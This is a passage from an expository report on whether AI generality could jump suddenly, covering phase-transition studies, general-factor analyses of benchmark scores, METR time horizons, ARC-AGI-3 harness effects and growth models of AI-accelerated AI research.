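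The clearest case comes from a simpler network. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied how a single layer learns to copy the previous token, the first of the two steps that an induction head needs. Their control parameter is the number of training sequences. Their order parameters measure how strongly the attention head follows each of two patterns, one that spreads attention evenly over the whole sequence and one that concentrates it on the previous token.

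Lavie and colleagues derived a function that gives each pattern a score, where lower is better, based on how well it fits the data and how readily the network's parameters can produce it. With softmax, the standard form of attention, the function has two minima, one for each pattern. More data lowers the copying minimum. At about 300 sequences the two are equally low, and beyond that copying becomes the best solution. This is a first-order transition, and the loss drops abruptly at the same point. When they trained real networks, the results closely matched the theory.

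Softmax turns an attention head's scores into shares that add up to one. When the researchers replaced it with a simpler, linear form, the jump disappeared. The network learned to spread its attention evenly, in a continuous transition, and then shifted gradually towards copying. So the same task and data can produce either a sudden or a gradual change, depending on one detail of the network's design.

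Lavie and colleagues conclude that nothing observable in the softmax network gives warning of the jump, but their theory predicts where it will happen. For long sequences of length L, the critical amount of data grows roughly as L(ln L)², and their experiments confirmed the predicted boundary for different sequence lengths and vocabularies. Understanding the mechanism can therefore make it possible to predict a jump that performance alone would not reveal in advance. So far, the theory covers only one layer, one attention head and sequences of random symbols. It also relies on the limit of an infinitely wide network, and a true discontinuity requires an infinite limit of some kind.

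A complete test for a phase transition, as physicists use the term, would also show how the transition changes with system size. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) does this, with temperature as the control parameter and a form of magnetisation as the order parameter. However, its "language model" is a set of random rules for generating sentences and doesn't learn.

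### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why a network's overall loss falls so smoothly if it learns some skills abruptly. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some skills are needed much more often than others in the training data, and networks learn the most frequently needed ones first.

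Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and that lacking a skill costs the same amount each time it is needed. After a network has learned the first n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + …,

which is close to 1/n. A network with 10 skills still has about 5.8% of the original avoidable loss, one with 100 has about 0.6%, and one with 1,000 has about 0.06%. The loss falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in the number of skills, which is a smooth power law. Learning the hundredth skill removes only about 0.006% of the original loss, so nobody would notice it on the overall curve. But on a test of that skill alone, the score would leap from nothing to full marks.

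Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted pattern on artificial data. They also sorted a language model's behaviour into skills using its gradients, which indicate how training would change its parameters. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law their theory requires, though they call this finding tentative.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model can predict accurately how the loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) also derives a power law, but from the time a network spends trapped behind barriers of random height, without assuming anything about how often each skill is used. A smooth loss curve is therefore only weak evidence for the quantization model.

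### From one skill to generality

The same reasoning applies to breadth. Suppose each task on the earlier list of 1,000 cognitive tasks depends on a separate skill that networks learn abruptly. If the skills appear at widely different scales, the number of tasks a system can do rises steadily, even though it learns each skill suddenly. The thresholds in Wei and colleagues' table are consistent with this, since the highest is about 28,000 times the lowest, although they come from different models and training methods.

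Generality would jump only if a system gained many skills at once, which could happen if they all depended on one missing component. If 600 of the 1,000 tasks needed that component and the system had everything else they required, adding it would immediately take the system past the halfway mark. Long-term memory might be such a component, because much human work depends on it and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

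Induction heads are the best experimental example of a component with wide uses, but they form early in training, even in small models that are nowhere near AGI, so they evidently leave most of the other requirements for AGI unmet. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found is another candidate for a sudden change with wide effects, because performance on four of their 12 tests began to improve there. However, those four covered only exams and school mathematics, and performance on the other eight had been improving all along.

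In *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*, Chae (2026) applies the idea of a phase transition to intelligence as a whole. He treats a mind as a system of equations and calls it superintelligent if a substantial share of its internal activity dies away very slowly while the overall level of activity stays stable. This criterion is precise, but Chae deliberately defines it without reference to performance on tasks, so someone would still have to show that a system that meets it can do more kinds of things than one that does not.

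To test for a jump in generality, researchers would need to train a single family of models at closely spaced sizes, with several random seeds at each size, and test them on a large set of unrelated tasks with finely graded scores. If the share of tasks the models could do rose steeply over the same narrow range of compute for most seeds, that would be much better evidence of a jump in generality than any number of jumps in single skills.

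## Statistical tests for a single general ability in language models

To detect a jump in generality, researchers need a way to measure it. Psychologists have faced a similar problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests.

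If one dimension accounts for nearly all the differences between AI models, researchers can rank every model on it, and a committee could set one threshold and call every model above it AGI. If performance depends on several abilities that vary separately, a model can be above the threshold for one ability and below it for another, so there may be many boundaries.

### Finding one dimension in a table of scores

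Suppose that five models take three tests.

| Model | Law | Maths | Coding | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 20 | −2.0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 10 | −1.2 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 30 | −0.4 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 50 | 2.0 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1.6 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Here the correlation is 0.8 between law and each of the other tests, and 0.7 between maths and coding.

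Principal component analysis (PCA) first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum, called the first component, has weights of about 0.59 for law and 0.57 each for maths and coding. It captures 84% of the variation in the table, so one number per model can replace three with little loss. The second component, which captures the most of the remaining variation, contrasts maths with coding. It accounts for 10% of the total variation and mostly reflects model B's weakness at coding.

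If every pair of K tests had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Even if three tests were unrelated, the first component would account for 33% of the variance, and chance correlations can make that share much higher when there are few models. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis. They shuffle each test's scores among the models thousands of times and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95% of the shuffled tables.

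Both PCA and factor analysis, a related method that excludes variation unique to each test, depend on differences between models. If every model scores zero on a test, that test has no effect on the result. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories on the ten-ability AGI score, so applying either method to those two models would not reveal that gap. A set of models can therefore show a strong general factor even if all of them lack something that most human work requires.

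### A pattern in the scores or a cause of them

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of Spearman's factor. One is a statistical regularity, the first component of a set of scores. The other is a causal capacity that makes a mind good at many tasks. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the first does not establish the second. Suppose a mind has a large pool of unrelated small skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half the skills they need, which produces a correlation of about 0.5. That is close to the human average, although this imaginary mind has no general capacity.

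In AI, scores on different benchmarks, the standard tests for models, may also be correlated because developers choose what to improve. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The boundary of AGI would differ, because a model could gain many abilities at once in the deep world, while each would need separate work in the contingent one.

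### One factor in hundreds of models

Ilić and Gignac carried out the largest of these studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, revised 2024). They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. All correlations between their 12 tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

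Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. That model failed, and they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge. However, nine of the 12 tests came from the MMLU exam questions, and none involved images or memory. They accept that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor, and they call it "artificial general ability" because they doubt that it shows true AGI.

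Gignac and E. T. Szodorai had earlier proposed defining AGI by this pattern of correlations rather than by a human level of skill, since people show the pattern at every level of ability. On that definition, a group of weak models could have general intelligence, and there would be no threshold of skill to cross.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single factor when they analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and parallel analysis supported no others.

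Other analyses found more than one dimension. The *ADELE technical blog* cites 2023 work by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog links such conflicting findings to tests that cover too few kinds of ability. Even MMLU alone may measure more than one ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that the two groups into which the test's designers divided its questions do not measure a single interchangeable ability.

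In Epoch AI's more varied collection of benchmarks, the first component captured only about half the variation. A second component was borderline distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the component was named "Claudiness". Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding and computer use had not also made its models exceptional at advanced maths. The analysis filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

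### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer asked how the general factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible scores were available. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variation. He then dropped the science test, which raised the number of models with complete results to 22, and analysed four periods separately.

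| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last decline came with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Krakauer suggests that developers had begun to specialise, after a period in which they all built larger models and trained them on more data.

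Four models are too few to confirm that a second factor had appeared, as Krakauer acknowledges, and too few for parallel analysis. The 64% is also hard to interpret. When he shuffled the scores of the eight models in the second period, the first component's share exceeded 61% in one shuffle out of twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. When he instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component's share on the four tests stayed above 90%.

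The better evidence of a decline comes from the five-test set, where the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the maximum, the differences between models shrink and random error accounts for more of them, which lowers correlations even if the models are no more specialised.

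Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill against another. When he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between what remained of the test scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because the five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition maths still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school maths with programming, which hints at two narrower abilities beneath the general one.

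### Other explanations for the correlations

A general factor could appear simply because later models are better at everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years will show high correlations for this reason. Krakauer tested this most directly, by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and keeping only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share on five tests fell from 90% to 77%, but remained far larger than chance would produce. Ilić and Gignac's models were mostly less than a year old, so release dates probably matter less there. Haznitrama and colleagues did not correct for release date, and neither did Epoch AI in its component analysis.

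Model size raises a similar problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. It fitted a large set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. This suggests that the general factor partly measures what developers put into a model, and so resembles a control parameter more than an order parameter. Models may still have a general capacity, because if larger networks have more of it, correcting for size would remove it from the results too. Size also doesn't fully explain the factor, since its correlation with general ability was only 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's sample.

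None of these studies can rule out shared training data as the cause. Developers train most language models on much the same internet text, so a model that absorbs more of it may improve on every test the text helps with. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicate models, but quite different models can still learn from the same websites. A proper test would require families of models trained on deliberately different text.

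Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to the maximum, tend to hide a general factor. They therefore weaken Krakauer's claim of a decline more than the finding that the factor exists. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in a much larger sample, which counts somewhat against a split, but they pooled all their models and did not test for change over time.

Developers also optimise for well-known tests, which could make separate abilities rise together. Epoch AI suggests checking whether a test that developers have not prepared for also follows the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by adapting three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one of the tests, which asks for the missing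 piece in a grid of pictures. People average about 81% on such picture puzzles and found a version written in symbols harder, whereas the models did better with symbols. The samples are tiny, but the result suggests that a model could score far above any line drawn on the general factor and still be poor at visual reasoning.

### Where a line could go

Even if the general factor is real and has one cause, its scale has no obvious place for a boundary. Krakauer rescaled the first component so that the weakest of his 19 models, Llama 2, scored 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, scored 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14, GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-4o scored 86. The scale includes only models, so it doesn't show where human level is.

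The distances on such a scale are also partly a matter of choice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with IQ. An increase in IQ from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130, because the statistical model sets the intervals. Stretching part of the scale can make a gradual rise look like a jump, as a change of scoring rule can. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the index's method, acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, though the number predicts benchmark scores well.

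### Measuring the breadth of one system

A general factor is a property of a group, so it cannot show how general any one model is. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues devised a measure that can. They rate each task's difficulty h and record ψ(h), the share of tasks at that difficulty that a system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve,

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

and its spread is

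S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S. It is highest when a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. In the following example, difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

| System | Tasks it solves | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| C | All up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 |

A and B solve the same number of tasks if the tasks are spread evenly over the scale, but B might solve every maths problem and fail every question about language. C is as general as A, though much weaker.

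Capability and generality can vary independently. Among 496 people who solved maze puzzles, the correlation between capability and a rescaled version of generality was 0.03. No single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variation in their scores, yet some of them were very general. On puzzles about continuing a series of letters, two simple computer programs had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. A definition of AGI based on this measure would need a minimum for each quantity, since B would qualify on capability alone and C on generality alone.

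The result also depends on the source of the difficulty ratings. If they come from people, a model that proves theorems but fails picture puzzles that most people solve is a specialist, because it solves hard tasks and fails easy ones. If they come from other language models' success rates, the puzzles may count as hard and the theorems as easy, and the same model could have almost perfect generality.

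## Jumps and trends in the measured progress of leading models

Researchers need scores over time to see whether AI has already crossed a boundary, and they now have a fairly detailed record from 2023 to November 2026. In a jump in generality, new models would score well above the trend on many unrelated tests at once, and their successors would stay above the old trend. A leap on one test could come from special training for that test, and a leap that later models fail to repeat could be a measurement error. A jump differs from a bend, where progress speeds up and stays faster without any one model standing out.

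### A common scale for many tests

Single benchmarks don't last long enough to show long-term progress. Epoch AI notes that leading models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. After that, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one longer record. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by using models that were tested on several of them. If a model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores help to show how much harder the new one is. Models tested on only one of the two can then be placed on the same scale.

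For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve like the one in the earlier worked example, with the model's ECI in place of effective compute. If the best models gain 14 ECI points a year, their expected score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 90% in under eight months when the steepness k is 0.5, and in more than three years when k is 0.1. Steady growth in ECI can therefore produce an abrupt rise on a single benchmark.

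By Epoch AI's figures, the best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI also found a bend in the trend, with the best score rising about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The rate has been roughly steady since. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's score was close to the trend.

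Anthropic's progress looks less steady. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then continued at its earlier rate. METR's data on newer, unreleased models do not fit that pattern.

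A one-time jump in scores (a step) is easy to confuse with a faster rate of progress (a bend). Suppose a company's models had been gaining 14 points a year. After a year at 1.9 times that rate, they would be 12.6 points above the old trend, but a single jump of 12.6 points on top of the usual gain would bring them to the same score. Only the scores of models released during that year or after it can distinguish the two.

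METR warned, among other things, that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A company that starts behind can double its pace without changing the trend in the best score by any company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to catching up.

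### How long a task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure expresses progress in units of human work. Its researchers, including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. They found a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, and a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

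Growth has been faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied yearly growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

METR's time horizons seem to have started doubling faster around 2024, with no obvious leap. Some of the speed-up may come from measuring task difficulty by how long people take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR put Claude 3 Opus at about 4 minutes in March 2024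 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour in February 2025, so leading models were moving through this easier range just as the doubling sped up. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ECI does not use human completion times and also started rising faster at about the same time.

METR's trend is more reliable than its individual time horizons, so a modest jump in its record could easily be noise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* adds that an earlier set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models, so one or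 two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably.

A large jump could also go unseen if the tests can't reliably measure the most capable models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in the spring of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse when a task needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of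 the designs useful.

### Half the time or four times in five

A time horizon also depends on the required success rate. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two estimates imply that b is about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute, though the fit included few tasks that short.

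Suppose two committees each call a system general once it can do one-hour tasks, but one requires a 50% success rate and the other 80%. If time horizons double every four months and the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape, the second committee will announce AGI about ten months after the first. The delay would be about fifteen months based on METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR later made a correction that lowered recent values.

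Models also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, although METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an older model. In one breakdown, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as they improved, so the rise in success rates doesn't reliably measure how much the agents improved.

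Naam estimates horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation from the ECI would give. Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while a specialist in the field may need only a tenth as long. Even a tenfold correction would leave Naam's horizons three or four times shorter than the extrapolated ones.

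### A test that models failed and then passed

The index and the horizons show no leap, but one test does. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system good at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Someone who plays decent chess after twenty games has shown more intelligence than a program that needed twenty million. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knows and how much practice it gets. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs his tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

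Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

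The best model scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it came out in March 2026. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved a game would need many more actions than a person. A model therefore tends to do either very badly or very well on a game, which helps explain why the rise was so steep. Astra was close to the trend on the ECI, so its leap on ARC-AGI-3 did not come with similar leaps on most other tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat it by 5.2 percentage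 points on a test of professional work, according to OpenAI's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### The model or the whole system

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day. A model plays the games through a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and steps. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

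| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, so that is the fair figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%.

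Other developers have also reported higher scores after changing the setup around a model. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30%.

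This raises the question of whether the model or the whole system might be general. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always tests the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize wants a shared harness so that it can compare companies fairly, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI has a good point about memory. Human players remember why they made their last move, so a model that loses its reasoning after every action is at a disadvantage. But engineers who know a test can build their understanding of it into the harness, and some of the ability then belongs to them.

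One way to tell these cases apart is to keep the harness fixed and change the tasks. If the same combination of model and harness also does well on unrelated work, it makes sense to call the system general, even if the model alone is not. The distinction between model and system is already becoming harder to draw. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a third harness, Astra built part of the system itself by writing tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted where patrols would move.

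The two scores also show that capability can jump without extra training. A graph of Astra's score against training compute would plot 62.7% and 99.9% at the same amount of compute. A developer could take a system past a legal or commercial definition of AGI by changing its settings long after training ended.

### Solved mathematics and unfinished office work

Scores in mathematics have also risen steeply. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, and OpenAI claims a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems between the two results, so they are not strictly comparable, but a rise of that size can't be mainly due to the corrections.

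Models have also begun to answer questions that no mathematician had answered. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when it upgraded to one with a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.76. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that this model "started producing groundbreaking results", which arrived one after another in a single discussion thread. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures for earlier models as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the newer model.

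A sudden change in what a system can do after a small change in a smooth quantity would fit a phase change, but there are less dramatic explanations. Solving an open problem is all-or-nothing, so partial progress doesn't show. Unsolved problems also pile up just beyond the reach of human mathematicians, so a system that slightly surpassed them might solve many at once. Loss is an unreliable control parameter too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved enormously through later stages of training.

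Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. One newsletter is weak evidence for such a claim, but the proof is written in Lean, so other mathematicians can check it by computer. Anthropic has reportedly cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The same generation of models still falls short at much more ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If the breakthroughs in mathematics had been part of a jump in generality, the models should have made a similar jump in this kind of work.

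### What an average can hide

An index can hide real jumps. If the score on one benchmark rose from 0% to 100% overnight, a plain average of 41 benchmarks would rise by only 2.4 percentage points. The ECI is more elaborate than an average, but it still gives each model a single number, so a jump in one field shows up mostly as a poor fit on that field's benchmarks. Many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth index, just as they can add up to a smooth loss curve.

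Single benchmarks can make progress look more sudden than it is, partly because of how people choose them. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark usually start near zero and any success looks like a breakthrough. Once models approach the maximum score, people move to a harder test, where the same thing can happen again. ARC-AGI-3 went through most of this cycle in six months.

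Researchers could check this more directly with Epoch AI's data by counting the benchmarks on which the best models pass the halfway mark each quarter. They could then compare that count with the number expected from the benchmarks' difficulty and a steady rise in ability. If generality jumped, many of these crossings would happen at about the same time. The ECI would also rise well above its trend, which hasn't happened in the public record. But the ECI covers only tasks that someone can score, and many of the failures that METR and Epoch AI found in November were on work that is hard to score, so a sudden improvement in judgement might barely affect the index.

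## Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research

No jump in generality appears in the public record so far, but AI could still cross a sharp threshold even if its capability rises smoothly. AI systems now help to build their successors. While that help is weak, it only speeds up progress somewhat. If it passed a certain strength, progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or computer chips.

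The arithmetic is the same as for Turing's atomic pile, with improvements to AI in place of ideas. If each improvement helps researchers make k more of the same size, one improvement that people make unaided leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements when k is below 1. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit. A steady rise in k would therefore have a modest effect for a long time and then an enormous one, even if no model were much better than the one before.

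### The feedback ratio

Economists usually study this process with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the level of AI software, defined so that S doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Let R be the amount of research. Then

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements are to find as the software gets better.

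Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Better software amounts to more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ − β). The path of growth depends on the feedback ratio, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each gain in software raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

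Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. In the model, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so two AIs can then run on the same chips. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last.

| Doubling | Papers needed, tripling each time | Time taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Time taken |
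|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In the right-hand case, progress accelerates even though every doubling takes more work. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, and the times add up to eight months, by which point the model predicts infinite progress. Physical limits would prevent that, but a great deal could happen first. The dividing line is r = 1, where the number of papers exactly doubles each time. In the table, r is about 0.6 on the left and 1.7 on the right.

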